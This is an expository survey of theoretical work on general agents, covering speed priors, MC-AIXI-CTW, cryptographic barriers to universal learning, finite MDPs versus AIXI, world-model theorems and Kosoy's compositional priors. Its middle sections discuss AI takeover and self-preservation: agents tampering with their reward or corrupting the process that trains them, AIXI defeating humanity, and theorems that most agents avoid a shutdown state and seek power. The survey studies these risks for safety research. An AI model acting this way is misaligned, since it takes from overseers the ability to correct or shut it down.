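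Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, from 2002, penalises slow programs instead of cutting them off. A simple form divides a program's usual weight by its running time, so a program that is ten bits longer must run 1,024 times faster to get the same weight. This makes the prior computable, because programs that run for more than *T* steps together contribute at most 1/*T*, which is negligible if *T* is large enough.

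But *T* may have to be huge, because a particular record of *n* bits can have a probability as low as 2^−*n*, and *T* then has to be at least about 2^*n*. A program that runs for *T* steps can be up to *T* bits long, so for a record of ten bits the obvious method may have to consider about 2^1024 programs. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (2016) analyses how well such priors predict and how much computing they need.

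### AIXI on a workstation

Veness and colleagues took a different route and gave up most of the generality. Their agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, replaces both expensive parts of the formula.

To make predictions, the agent averages over context trees, which predict each bit from the bits just before it, and gives small trees more weight. There are 458,330 trees of depth five or less, and the experiments used depths of 32 to 96. The agent doesn't need to list them all. Because the trees share branches, a method called context-tree weighting can compute the exact average over all of them, and the time it takes for each new bit is proportional to the depth.

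The agent plans by sampling possible futures, using most of its samples on promising actions. With four actions, 16 observations and a horizon of eight steps, full expectimax must consider about 2.8 × 10^14 futures, even if rewards are ignored. The agent used only 500 samples for a problem of this size.

Veness and colleagues tested it on nine tasks. It came close to the best possible performance on the eight smaller ones:

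| Task | Steps of experience | Search time per action |
|---|---|---|
| Find the goal in a corridor of four cells | 5,000 | 0.1 s |
| Find cheese in a small maze | 2,500 | 0.5 s |
| Listen, then open the door without the tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 s |
| The same, but stand up before opening | 50,000 | 12.6 s |
| Find the corner of a 4 × 4 grid without seeing | 25,000 | 0.3 s |
| Noughts and crosses against random moves | 500,000 | 4.1 s |
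| Rock-paper-scissors against a predictable opponent | 10,000 | 2.5 s |
| Poker with three cards | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s |

It matched or beat two earlier general learning methods on all eight tasks. The ninth was a version of Pacman with about 10^60 states, in which the agent saw only nearby walls and a few signs of food and ghosts. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill.

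These results showed for the first time that AIXI could lead to a working program, but much of AIXI had to be given up to build it. Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to handle real images or sound, because the trees would have to be too large. Exploring as AIXI would requires planning over a long horizon, which took too much computation, so they made the agent take random actions during training. Like the tabular theorems, their theorem about the agent's long-run performance assumes that no mistake is permanent. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still describes algorithms that approximate AIXI as impractical.

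### Short programs and secret codes

With a time limit, AIXI is computable, since every program either finishes in time or gets cut off. But it is not tractable, because the number of programs doubles with each extra bit of length. Context-tree weighting avoids searching through every tree by using what the trees have in common. If modern cryptography is secure, no similar shortcut exists for programs in general.

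The time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity of a string, written K^*t*, is the length of the shortest program that prints the string within *t* steps. A computer can find it by trying every program in order of length, but this takes exponential time. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is a well-known candidate, since recovering the primes from the product seems much harder. Private-key encryption and digital signatures are possible if and only if one-way functions exist.

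*On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Liu and Pass, 2020) proves that one-way functions exist if and only if K^*t* is mildly hard to compute on average, meaning that every efficient algorithm gets it wrong for at least a small but not negligible share of strings.

One direction of their proof starts from pseudorandom generators, which exist if one-way functions do. Such a generator turns a short secret key, say 256 bits, into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses. A million bits of its output have a short, fast description, the generator plus the key, whereas a million real coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than a million bits. An efficient algorithm that always computed K^*t* correctly would therefore distinguish the two and break the generator. Liu and Pass had to do more work to cover algorithms that are only usually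 right.

For the other direction, consider a function that takes a program, runs it for *t* steps and returns the program's length and its output. Reversing this function means finding a program of a given length that prints a given string. Anyone who could do that could find the shortest program by trying each length in turn. So if K^*t* is hard to compute, this function is hard to reverse.

No efficient learner can be universal. If a world's observations are the output of a pseudorandom generator with an unknown key, a short, fast program describes that world completely, so Solomonoff's method would soon predict it almost perfectly. An efficient learner would do no noticeably better than guessing, because better predictions would distinguish the generator's output from random bits, which would break the generator.

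Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin proved in 1990 that efficient universal prediction is possible if and only if one-way functions do not exist. *Universal Inductive Inference of Quantum States* (2026) notes that this barrier remains even if the learner gets any polynomial number of observations and is allowed a constant error rate. Goldberg and colleagues show that secure cryptography also rules out much weaker goals, such as doing slightly better than chance, on average, at learning arbitrary small circuits. These limits are conditional because nobody has proved that one-way functions exist.

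*Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2025) showed that the main obstacle is the difficulty of estimating K^*t*. If an efficient algorithm could estimate K^*t* well enough, an efficient learner could predict any sequence that a short, fast program generates. For a fixed level of confidence, the learner would need only about *s*/ε² observations, as Solomonoff's method does.

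They also proved, without any unproven assumption, that for any fixed accuracy there is an efficient method of predicting the next bit that succeeds on every source of data where some efficient method succeeds, and they constructed it. The method may be too slow to use in practice, and it predicts without choosing actions. Still, it shows that a learner can do without learning every short, fast program, which is the task the barrier applies to. As Goldberg and colleagues point out, the success of practical machine learning does not contradict the barrier, because nobody has shown that practical methods can learn arbitrary circuits.

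Kosoy's frugal universal prior therefore cannot simply be the Solomonoff prior with a time limit. If one-way functions exist, it has to leave out some short, fast programs, or at least leave them unlearned, while still including the programs that describe the real world.

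## Does an unrealistic model tell us anything about general intelligence?

A table of states cannot describe a workshop with 20 machines, and no computer can run AIXI. Critics of each model have doubted that its theorems apply to general intelligence at all. Together, their complaints amount to this argument:

1. A theorem about a model applies to a real system only if the system shares the features that produce the result.
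2. Small models lack some central features of general intelligence, and AIXI lacks others.
3. Theorems about these models therefore do not apply to generally intelligent systems.

The complaints come from people who often disagree with each other. Michael Cohen, who has spent much of his career on safety in the AIXI setting, thinks that finite MDPs miss many of the difficulties of general intelligence. AIXI Labs, a safety organisation launched in 2026, objects that textbook reinforcement learning ignores traps. Kosoy, who works with MDPs, told Petillo that AIXI is a "non-starter" for anything computable. A critic in an online debate doubted the relevance of research on idealised agents, saying it had persistently failed to connect to real systems. They all assume the first step of the argument, which holds for some kinds of theorem but not others.

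### What finite MDPs are for

Cohen argued in an online post against treating the world as a finite MDP, and asked what a designer gains by doing so. The main gain is that the agent never has to evaluate the same plan twice. An agent that has ten actions and plans ten steps ahead has 10^10 possible plans. If the world has only 1,000 states, the agent can store the value of each state at each stage and needs only about 100,000 calculations.

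Cohen expected this to matter little for an advanced agent, which would succeed mainly by never considering most plans. A mechanic with a broken machine thinks of only two or three repairs. A designer can replace the table of values with a neural network, but most of the agent's ability may then come from the network, and it is unclear whether thinking in terms of states helps to explain that ability. Cohen instead proposed treating the whole history as the state, as AIXI does, and assuming that the agent has good shortcuts for planning. Cohen concluded that finite MDPs may do no harm but are not the natural default for safety research.

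Kosoy replied that finite MDPs are a good warm-up, because regret bounds are easier to prove for them and some of the techniques extend to continuous states. Cohen guessed that continuous MDPs would not be much more powerful than finite ones if small changes in state have small effects. Kosoy disagreed, because any POMDP becomes a continuous MDP when the agent's beliefs about the hidden state are treated as the state. Finding the best policy for a POMDP is PSPACE-hard, so almost certainly no efficient method exists, whereas a finite MDP can be solved in polynomial time.

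Kosoy also thought Cohen might have had in mind only learners that assume nothing about how states resemble each other and so have to visit each one. With a richer prior, regret can depend on the dimension of the hypothesis class, which may be far smaller than the number of states.

They disagreed most sharply over regret bounds. Cohen called them unrealistic for a general agent, since no action in the real world is fully reversible and any choice the agent makes for itself could be a lasting mistake. Kosoy answered that a regret bound stated in terms of the agent's own beliefs needs only some actions to be approximately reversible, as they are in reality. Kosoy also regards good performance in worlds without traps as a sanity test that can rule out an algorithm as unsuitable for general intelligence but cannot show that it is suitable.

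Cohen and Kosoy agreed that finite MDPs leave out some of what makes general intelligence difficult. They disagreed about whether a model has to include those difficulties to be worth studying. Alex Turner, who was then working on theorems about power-seeking, sided with Kosoy. Turner agreed that MDPs are unrealistic, but said that starting with more complex environments would have taken much more time for little benefit.

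### Toy tests and analogies

Kosoy later defended an even simpler model, a variant of the linear bandit. Kosoy's regret bound for it was one of the first substantial ones for infra-Bayesian agents, which plan for the worst case within a set of possibilities. Such agents might have needed hopelessly large amounts of data, and if that had been true even in a linear bandit, there would have been little point in trying them in richer worlds. The bound showed that they do not need that much data here, although nobody has yet found an efficient algorithm for the problem. Kosoy thinks this is probably because nobody has got round to looking for one, and leaves open whether linear models will have any place in the final theory.

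This fits a method that Kosoy describes in the discussion of *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, an essay by the safety researcher Steve Byrnes. Kosoy makes as many simplifying assumptions as necessary, as long as some of the core difficulty remains, then relaxes them one at a time. For example, an early model of an AI system that learns from a human user assumed that the user's most likely action was always the best one. The next assumed only that the user sometimes takes the best action and never enters a trap, and a third assumed even less.

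Byrnes doubts that the method will lead to general intelligence. Today's regret proofs are ordinary statistical learning theory and make no reference to the failures that worry safety researchers, such as an agent tampering with its own reward. If one of these failures is real and only a specific design feature prevents it, any proof that guarantees good behaviour must use that feature. Byrnes expects proofs about general agents to be full of such details.

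Kosoy replied with an analogy from cryptography. A proof that a protocol is secure covers every possible attack within its assumptions, so nobody has to list the attacks. That is a fair answer about the form of the proof, but the proof still needs something that rules out the failures, and a model in which they cannot arise doesn't show what that might be.

Theory can also guide practice by analogy. Kosoy's example is Q-learning, which keeps a table with an estimated value for each action in each state. After each step, the algorithm moves one estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Deep Q-learning follows the same rule but replaces the table with a neural network. Theorists can prove that the table version learns but can prove little about the network version, which engineers designed by analogy with the table version. Kosoy told Petillo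 that alignment might work the same way, with proofs about a toy algorithm and a practical algorithm that resembles it.

The example supports using toy models to invent algorithms. It gives less support to using them for safety, because the proof for the table does not carry over to the network that replaces it. In the discussion of Byrnes's essay, Kosoy goes beyond analogy and argues that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm, including the deep ones, must have regret that vanishes in the long run under some natural prior. For deep learning, nobody yet knows what that prior is or how fast the regret shrinks.

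### The case for AIXI

Cole Wyeth, a researcher at AIXI Labs, concedes in *What makes a theory of intelligence useful* that MDPs have probably been far more useful in practice than AIXI, though this may be changing as AI becomes more general. Wyeth proposes three tests for a theory of intelligence: its results should not depend on arbitrary choices in the definitions, an agent should be able to learn whatever the theory leaves unspecified, and engineers should be able to turn it into a system they can train by small, continuous adjustments. Solomonoff's method of prediction does well on these tests. AIXI does worse, partly because a bad choice of universal machine can ruin it. Wyeth suspects that giving AIXI a long record of past interactions before it starts to act would overcome this.

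The argument for using AIXI, even though it is unrealistic, is that it can at least express the alignment problem. In *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, Wyeth points out that AIXI pursues only its reward, so it is hard to imagine it being friendly, and that its prior is rich enough to show how it might defeat humanity. Wyeth also thinks AIXI has roughly the right structure. It plans with a learned predictive model that its designers cannot easily inspect, and pretrained neural networks are close to being such models. The match is imperfect because reinforcement learning trains a network to behave in certain ways without producing a separate planner to examine.

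At AIXI Labs, Wyeth goes further and provisionally holds that AIXI is the "minimal model rich enough" to capture the alignment problem for superintelligence. The organisation sees the central question as how an agent can learn to act on people's behalf without corrupting the process that teaches it. Some ways of corrupting that process are traps, so the question cannot arise in a theory that excludes traps. AIXI Labs would rather study efficient algorithms if any came with proofs for such general worlds. But it considers requiring worst-case efficiency too strict, because AI has always used learned shortcuts on problems that are intractable in the worst case.

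Wyeth says in the discussion of *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* that statements about AIXI will hold for real systems "only asymptotically" at best. The only guarantees that might carry over are those that still hold after multiplication by an unknown constant. Suppose that, in a simple world, a real system's total prediction error is ten times AIXI's. This hardly matters over a billion predictions, but it matters a great deal if one of the errors is irreversible. Wyeth therefore doubts that such guarantees could ensure that an AI system has the right values, and puts more hope in systems that do limited damage while people correct them.

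All this assumes that real systems come to resemble AIXI. AIXI Labs believes that reinforcement learning agents with long horizons converge towards some version of it as they become more powerful, but says that the claim needs more rigour. A commenter on the organisation's announcement thought that theorists could probably define a series of agents that approaches AIXI, but saw little reason to believe that the systems engineers actually train will do so. AIXI just maximises its reward, whereas engineers use rewards as signals to bring about the behaviour they want, and choose training methods that make those signals work. Another objection is that AIXI has its goal by definition, while a trained system may end up with a different goal from the one its designers rewarded.

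A defender of the field answered the critic's complaint that the theory lacks a connection to real systems by citing a successful prediction, that language models would be reasonably good at predicting data from a Solomonoff-like source without special training. The defender also cited work by Peter Bloem, who found that pretraining on a similar source improves a model's later predictions of text. These results connect the theory with working systems, but they concern prediction, where Solomonoff's theory was already strong. They do not show that trained agents choose actions as AIXI would.

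### Which theorems carry over

An impossibility result for a small model also holds for any larger class of worlds that includes that model. Jaksch and colleagues proved that every algorithm has high regret in some small MDP. This also applies to an algorithm for all computable worlds, because those worlds include these MDPs. It doesn't matter that the MDPs lack hidden states or traps. Kosoy's sanity test uses the same logic. But such results don't show that the actual world is one of the hard cases. For example, neural networks have learned a great deal despite the cryptographic barrier to universal learning.

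AIXI's unlimited computing power makes it useful for another sort of impossibility result. In the heaven-and-hell example, even AIXI has no safe way to find out which direction leads to hell, so a real agent with the same information has none either. This reasoning works only if the proof covers every possible agent. It doesn't apply to AIXI's failure under a dogmatic prior, because an agent with a better prior would avoid that failure.

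Proofs that something is possible are harder to extend, because they hold only under their assumptions. An algorithm that learns every small MDP may fail in a larger world. Still, one example is enough to refute a claim that something is impossible. Kosoy's bandit result shows that planning for the worst case does not always require an infeasible amount of data. AIXI shows that a single formula can define a general agent if we ignore limits on computation.

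The rates in regret bounds apply only partly to general intelligence. The √*T* in the bounds for linear bandits and tabular MDPs comes from averaging noisy results, which any agent in a noisy world has to do. The other factors come from the hypothesis class. The tabular learner takes astronomically long to learn the workshop because it assumes so little, so its learning time doesn't indicate how long it takes to understand a workshop.

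Claims about what most agents do are especially fragile, because they depend on how the theorist counts. Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in many MDPs, most reward functions have optimal policies that keep options open, which they treat as a form of seeking power. In one of Turner's examples, an agent can go down to a dead end or right towards three others. If it cares almost entirely about where it ends up, and each dead end is equally likely to be the best, going right is optimal in three cases out of four. If the lower dead end represents being shut down, most such agents will avoid it.

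Some readers objected that the count is arbitrary, since most reward functions would favour going down if the dead end below were a million different states. Turner answered that the agent's design and the task settle the number of states. In Pac-Man, being killed by the red ghost is one state if the agent sees one game-over screen, and a claim that it is a million states can be checked against what the agent sees. This answer works better for a video game than for a robot whose camera images never repeat. Another critic noted that the theorems generally do not cover random environments, or states in which the agent can take an action and then undo it.

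Turner later called the focus on optimal policies a serious error. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner and Tadepalli (2022), replaces optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. Roughly, a decision procedure is retargetable if changing its goal or some other setting can redirect it to different outcomes. An agent that stays alive can reach more outcomes than one that does not, so most settings lead it to stay alive, even if it is far from optimal. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) extends the argument to trained agents, though still in a finite MDP. Here, looking for the feature that produces the result made the theory more relevant, because optimality turned out to be unnecessary.

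Even a theorem that carries over to realistic agents may prove too little. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims: that power would help many agents reach their goals, that they will pursue it, and, much more strongly, that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help most people, but few would rob a bank for it, because they care about other things. Thorstad argues that Turner and colleagues' theorem does not establish the strongest claim, on which arguments about catastrophe depend.

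### A worked case: do general agents need world models?

*General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) proves that an agent in a controlled Markov process, which is an MDP without a fixed reward, cannot become good at many tasks without learning how its world works. Some engineers have hoped that agents could do without this learning. The proof requires that the process have finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and rules that never change. The agent must also be able to get from any state to any other. It receives goals made of up to *n* sub-goals in sequence, such as reaching one state and then another. To count as good at many tasks, it must achieve each goal with a probability at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

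The proof recovers the world model from the agent's choices. Suppose that machine 3 in the workshop overheats on 30% of its runs without oil. The agent can meet its goal in either of two ways. It can press the left button, then run the machine dry 20 times and see it overheat at most *k* times. Or it can press the right button first and then see it overheat more than *k* times. The best choice depends on *k*:

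| *k* | Chance of at most *k* | Chance of more than *k* | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24% | 76% | Right |
| 5 | 42% | 58% | Right |
| 6 | 61% | 39% | Left |
| 7 | 77% | 23% | Left |

An optimal agent switches to the left button at *k* = 6, and 6/20 is 0.3, the true probability. An agent with δ = 0.3 might already switch at 5, which would give an estimate of 0.25. By repeating this for every transition, an observer can reconstruct the rules of the world without looking inside the agent. For a transition with probability *p*, the error is at most

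√(2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

With *p* = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the limit is about 0.07 for goals of 101 steps and 0.007 for goals of 10,001 steps. With *p* = 0.01 and 101 steps, it is about 0.015, which is more than *p* itself, so a competent agent may know almost nothing about rare events.

The result depends on planning ahead. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent can be optimal at goals that concern only the next step even if nothing useful about the transition probabilities can be learned from its policy. A theorist who studied only bandits, where actions have no later consequences, would have missed the main theorem. The result requires a model with several steps, but apparently not a very large one.

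Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random world with 20 states and five actions. The agents violated the theorem's competence assumption, because at every depth they failed completely at some goals. The average error of the recovered model still shrank as 1/√*n*, the rate the theorem predicts for more competent agents. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) later proved a version that requires low regret only on average.

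Changing the environment had a larger effect than changing the agent. Richens and colleagues thought that agents would probably face even stronger demands in realistic worlds with hidden states. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to hidden states and to agents that act partly at random, provided that δ is below ½. But the goals in this version refer to the hidden states, so an agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. Delay isn't penalized, and after its first choice the agent can do no better than move at random. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for delay might make the theorem false. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, the agent may not need to know the underlying world. In the extreme case, where everything looks the same to the agent, a world model can't help it achieve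 such goals.

Hidden states can therefore weaken the conclusion as well as strengthen it. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, avoid the problem by asking only for a model that predicts observations, but they have to assume resets, which let an observer recreate the same history and question the agent again. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) drops the assumption that someone tells the agent which task or world it is in, so what the agent knows about the world has to be in its memory. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) accepts the choice of goals as a valid assumption but calls the goals unnatural.

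Cifuentes still assumes that the agent can always return to any state. The proof needs this because an agent cannot run machine 3 dry 20 times if the first overheating destroys the machine. A different set of goals might still reveal the probability, but the theorem does not cover that case. Richens and colleagues hope that safety researchers will one day extract world models from capable agents and use them to check the agents' plans. The events that matter most for such checks are often rare or irreversible. The error bound is weak for rare events, and the theorem excludes irreversible ones.

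## Rich world models at feasible cost: compositional hypotheses

A capable agent may need a model of its world, but that model is sometimes too large to store as a table. For the workshop with 20 machines, the table would need rows for 10^20 states. Kosoy proposes describing the world in a language that builds large models from small parts but is weak enough that a computer can still learn and plan with it.

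### Four demands on a prior

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* asks for a prior, the frugal universal prior, with four properties:

1. It gives more weight to hypotheses that are simpler to describe.
2. It is rich enough to contain sophisticated models of the real world.
3. For each hypothesis, a computer can find a nearly optimal policy in feasible time, for example in time polynomial in the length of the history and of the hypothesis's description.
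4. If there are no traps, a feasible algorithm can learn the true hypothesis with low regret.

Kosoy thinks the fourth demand is probably stronger than the third, since a learner must discover the right hypothesis as well as act on it. The second demand requires a large hypothesis class, while the third and fourth are easiest to meet with a small one. The Solomonoff prior meets only the first two demands, and priors over MDPs with few states meet only the last two.

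### Why a time limit is not enough

If modern cryptography is secure, no efficient learner can learn every short, fast program, so limiting how long AIXI's programs can run is not enough to make learning feasible. Planning can also be too hard, even for an agent that already knows which program describes its world.

An agent might face a panel with 100 switches and 400 lamps. Each lamp depends on three of the switches and stays dark for only one of their eight combinations. At each step the agent flips one switch, then earns one point for every lit lamp. It knows the wiring, sees the whole panel and can undo any flip. A short program can simulate this world in a fraction of a second, so it passes any sensible time limit. Yet finding the best setting is an NP-hard problem called maximum satisfiability. There are about 1.3 × 10^30 settings, and on the hardest panels of this kind, the time every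 known method takes grows exponentially with the size of the panel.

A time limit restricts how much computation it takes to simulate a world, but the agent also needs a limit on how much it takes to act well in that world. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* suggests that time limits work badly because they are "extraneous to the compositional properties of the language". A planner that knows a program finishes within a million steps still doesn't know how the program's parts fit together.

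Kosoy has since become less sure that a time-limited Solomonoff prior is hopeless for learning. If hidden random keys are the only obstacle, an efficient learner might still satisfy a weaker guarantee that allows extra regret in worlds with such keys, though this is so far only a conjecture.

### Parts and scales

Kosoy hopes to do better by relying on two regularities. The first is that many processes run side by side with little effect on each other. For example, someone choosing an exercise routine and a research project for next month can mostly treat these as separate decisions. With 1,000 options for each, they would compare 2,000 options instead of a million pairs.

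The other regularity is that processes run on different scales of time and space. Planning a trip to Paris involves choosing dates, finding a flight on a website and moving a finger to the right key. The traveller doesn't have to think about the airport escalator while booking the ticket. Kosoy expects a theory of such structure to show how learners can exponentially reduce the data and computing time they need.

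### Ten machines in a row

A factored MDP expresses the first of these regularities. Its state is a list of variables, and each variable's next value depends on the current values of only a few variables.

Suppose ten machines stand in a row, each either running or broken, and each takes parts from the one before it. At each step, a mechanic works on one machine or does nothing. If the mechanic works on a machine, it will be running at the next step. Otherwise, a broken machine stays broken, and a running machine keeps running with probability 0.95 if the machine before it is running and 0.8 if the machine before it is broken, because an uneven supply of parts tends to cause jams. For the first machine, this probability is always 0.95.

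An ordinary transition table stores a probability for each of 1,024 next states under every combination of 1,024 current states and 11 actions, or about 11.5 million numbers in all. The factored description has one table per machine. Each table lists the probability that the machine will be running at the next step for each combination of its own condition, whether the mechanic is working on it, and the previous machine's condition. The first machine's table has four numbers and each of the others has eight, for a total of 76.

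Multiplying these local probabilities gives any entry in the full table. For example, suppose only machine 3 is broken and the mechanic repairs it. Machine 3 will certainly run, machine 4 will run with probability 0.8, and each of the other eight will run with probability 0.95. The chance that all ten will run is therefore 0.8 × 0.95^8, or about 0.53.

| Machines | Full table | One table per machine | One shared table |
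|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.15 × 10^7 numbers | 76 | 8 |
| 20 | 2.3 × 10^13 numbers | 156 | 8 |

The last column assumes that all the machines are of the same type and treats the first machine as always having a good supply. Object-based models share knowledge in this way, applying whatever the learner finds out about one machine to all machines of that type.

Planning can still be hard, because local effects spread. If machine 1 breaks, machine 2 is more likely to break at the next step, then machine 3, and so on along the row. The mechanic can also be in only one place at a time, so the value of repairing machine 7 depends on the condition of all the others. The best policy may have a short form, such as "repair the broken machine nearest the front", but it may not. If it doesn't, the mechanic needs a list of 1,024 decisions for 10 machines and about a million for 20.

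The lamp panel is a factored MDP too, since each lamp's table has only eight rows. Even with unlimited time to plan in advance, an agent could not always store its policy in a compact form from which it could quickly read its next action. Liberatore, in *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies*, shows that some compactly described MDPs have policies that need more than polynomial space. The result assumes that the polynomial hierarchy, a series of ever harder classes of problems that begins with P and NP, does not collapse, and few complexity theorists expect it to.

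A language for the frugal universal prior therefore has to restrict how parts combine, as well as keep descriptions short.

### Compositional polytope-MDPs

Kosoy's compositional polytope-MDPs allow only combinations for which planning also splits into parts. The basic pieces are small MDPs in which the agent can get from any state to any other. For each piece, the planner works with the long-run share of time that the agent spends taking each action in each state. These shares cannot be negative, they add up to one, and the agent must enter each state as often as it leaves it. These linear conditions define a polytope, a shape with flat sides. The average reward is a weighted sum of the shares, so finding the best policy is a linear programming problem, which computers can solve efficiently.

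The language has two operations. The first, union, combines two pieces that do not affect each other, with only one active at a time. If each of 20 machines has ten conditions, their union has more than 10^20 states, but the planner only has to solve 20 problems with ten states each. The environment determines which machine is active, so union cannot describe a mechanic who has to choose between them.

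The second operation, time hierarchy, places fast processes inside the states of a slow one. Suppose customers' trust in the workshop is either high or low and can change once a month, while the workers choose every hour whether to rush or take care. Rushing earns 3 an hour and taking care earns 2, but high trust brings in another 2. If the workers take care for a share *c* of each month, trust will be high in the next month with probability *c*. Their average hourly income is then

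(3 − *c*) + 2*c* = 3 + *c*,

so they should always take care.

The planner treats *c* as a single action in the slow process. It needs only the hourly income that each value of *c* costs, not the order in which the workers rush or take care. Once the planner has chosen *c*, the hourly plan has its own goal of taking care, which is worthwhile only because it builds trust. Kosoy sees this as a natural formal version of instrumental values, the things an agent wants for the sake of something else.

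A planner can find the optimal policy in time polynomial in the length of the description, although the number of states may be exponential in that length. This requires that the rewards follow the same structure and that the fast processes be much faster than the slow ones. Under these conditions, the third demand is met, at least for worlds that the language can describe.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists what was still missing in 2023. The language did not yet specify how an agent's observations and actions relate to the states. There was no regret bound for learning an unknown environment of this kind, even with unlimited computing time. Kosoy also wanted more operations, which seem necessary because few real processes are either completely independent or neatly nested.

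### String machines and infra-Bayesian logic

String machines allow richer connections. In category theory, the general study of how structures combine, string diagrams show processes as boxes joined by strings that carry the output of one box to another. Kosoy uses these diagrams to build automata, which have a finite number of internal states and read their input one symbol at a time. The boxes can behave randomly, so a diagram can also describe an MDP.

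One version of the language can build any Turing machine, which brings back AIXI's difficulties, but there are natural ways to restrict it. Theorists could start with a weak version and make it more expressive until planning became infeasible. Nobody has worked out when that would happen, and planning and learning algorithms for these machines are still an open research topic.

An algorithm can identify an unknown ordinary automaton with two kinds of query: what the automaton does with a given input, and whether a proposed automaton is correct. If the proposal is wrong, the answer must include an input that shows this. The number of queries is polynomial in the number of states. For string machines, Kosoy wants the number of queries to depend on the size of the diagram instead, because a small diagram can describe an automaton with a huge number of states. For example, twenty ten-state machines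 side by side make an automaton with 10^20 states.

Infra-Bayesian logic describes a world through statements. In ordinary logic, a statement such as "machine 4 stops whenever machine 3 does" picks out the set of situations in which it is true. A statement in infra-Bayesian logic corresponds to an infradistribution, which is roughly a set of probability distributions, so it can also express a range of probabilities, such as "machine 3 overheats on 20 to 40 per cent of its runs without oil". A learner could join these two statements with "and" and leave open everything else about the workshop.

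Technical difficulties had kept Kosoy from fully defining what statements in the main, higher-order version mean. A first-order version is fully defined but seems less natural for environments in which an agent acts. The propositional version, the simplest, may be easier to compute with than classical propositional logic, in which the lamp panel is a typical hard problem. Kosoy describes the evidence for this as no more than hints.

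### Regular decision processes

Unlike the other three candidates, regular decision processes have a theorem about efficient learning. Ronen Brafman and Giuseppe De Giacomo proposed the model in 2019, in work on agents that need memory. What happens next can depend on the whole history, but only through what a finite automaton can track. Suppose a machine jams on the fourth run after each oiling, and the agent sees only whether it is running. The agent can't predict a jam from the latest observation alone, but it can with a four-state automaton that counts the runs.

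Ronca and De Giacomo proved in *Efficient PAC Reinforcement Learning in Regular Decision Processes* (2021) that an agent can learn a nearly optimal policy in polynomial time without knowing the automaton in advance. The agent explores, then treats two histories as the same state if what follows them looks statistically alike. Hutter's search for a map from histories to states has the same aim but no such guarantee.

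The time needed depends on the number of states in the automaton, how easily the agent can tell them apart, and how likely random exploration is to reach each one. The reachability assumption is that this probability is at least some minimum for every state. If a state lies behind 20 correct choices between two buttons, random exploration reaches it about once in a million attempts, so the polynomial bound may still be enormous.

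The automaton also has to list its states one by one. If each of 20 machines needs a four-state counter, the automaton for the whole workshop needs 4^20 states, or about 10^12. Regular decision processes give the learner a memory, but they don't solve the size problem of tabular MDPs.

### Solving a task in pieces

*Categorical Semantics of Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats MDPs as objects that can be glued together, and looks for conditions under which learning the parts of a task gives the same optimal policy as learning the whole. The framework also covers completing tasks in sequence, using symmetries, and removing dangerous states from a combined task.

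Researchers who verify probabilistic systems also compute with string diagrams of MDPs. Suppose a building has many rooms. The best way to act in one room depends on the value of leaving by each door, which depends on the other rooms. A planner can solve a room for the door values it needs, store the best trade-offs between the doors and reuse them wherever the same type of room appears. In a related approach, an agent learns to act inside each room, and a logical planner chooses the route.

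In these methods, a person usually supplies the division into rooms. A general learner would have to discover the division itself and decide whether rooms are the right parts to look for.

### CORAL's work in 2026

CORAL, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, is Kosoy's research group. Kosoy's proposal to hire a third researcher for the group listed two members, Kosoy and Alex Appel, and about $400,000 in spending over the previous year. The first of its three main topics was compositional learning theory. The other two were worlds with several agents and agents that reason about their own computations.

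The main published progress on compositional learning is a series of three papers about a simpler problem than control, predicting the next symbol in a sequence without random noise. Kosoy (2026), in *Stringological sequence prediction I*, wants a method that is fast, has a strong proven limit on its mistakes and eventually predicts a rich class of sequences almost perfectly. Earlier methods generally lack one of the three:

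| Method | Fast | Proven limit on mistakes | Rich class of noiseless sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff's method | No | Yes | Yes |
| Context-tree weighting | Yes | Yes | Often only periodic ones |
| Deep learning | Yes | No | Apparently |
| Kosoy's predictors | Yes | Yes | Yes, if highly structured |

The first paper assumes the sequence is hierarchical and describes it with a straight-line program, a list of rules that join shorter strings into longer ones. For a workshop's log, one rule might build a day from hourly entries, another a week from days, and another a year from weeks. The program's size is the total number of items on the right-hand sides of its rules.

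One of Kosoy's examples is the Fibonacci word. It starts with the strings 0 and 01, and each later string is the previous one followed by the one before that: 010, 01001, 01001010 and so on. A program with 29 rules and a size of 58 produces 1,346,269 symbols.

The predictor doesn't have to find the smallest program because it uses LZ77, a classic compression method that divides a sequence into factors. Each factor is either a new symbol or the longest possible copy of something earlier. For example, the factors of *abcabcab* are *a*, *b*, *c* and *abcab*. Since *abcab* also occurs at the start of the sequence, where it is followed by *c*, the predictor guesses *c*. If a factor has occurred in several places, each occurrence counts as a vote for the symbol that followed it.

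Every wrong guess eliminates at least half of the voters, because they voted for the wrong symbol. A sequence of *n* symbols provides fewer than *n* voters, so the predictor makes at most 1 + log₂ *n* mistakes per factor. With *m* factors, the total is at most *m*(1 + log₂ *n*). The number of factors never exceeds the size of the smallest straight-line program, so the predictor makes fewer than 1,240 mistakes on the 1.3 million symbols of the Fibonacci word. The memory it needs also grows with *m* log *n*.

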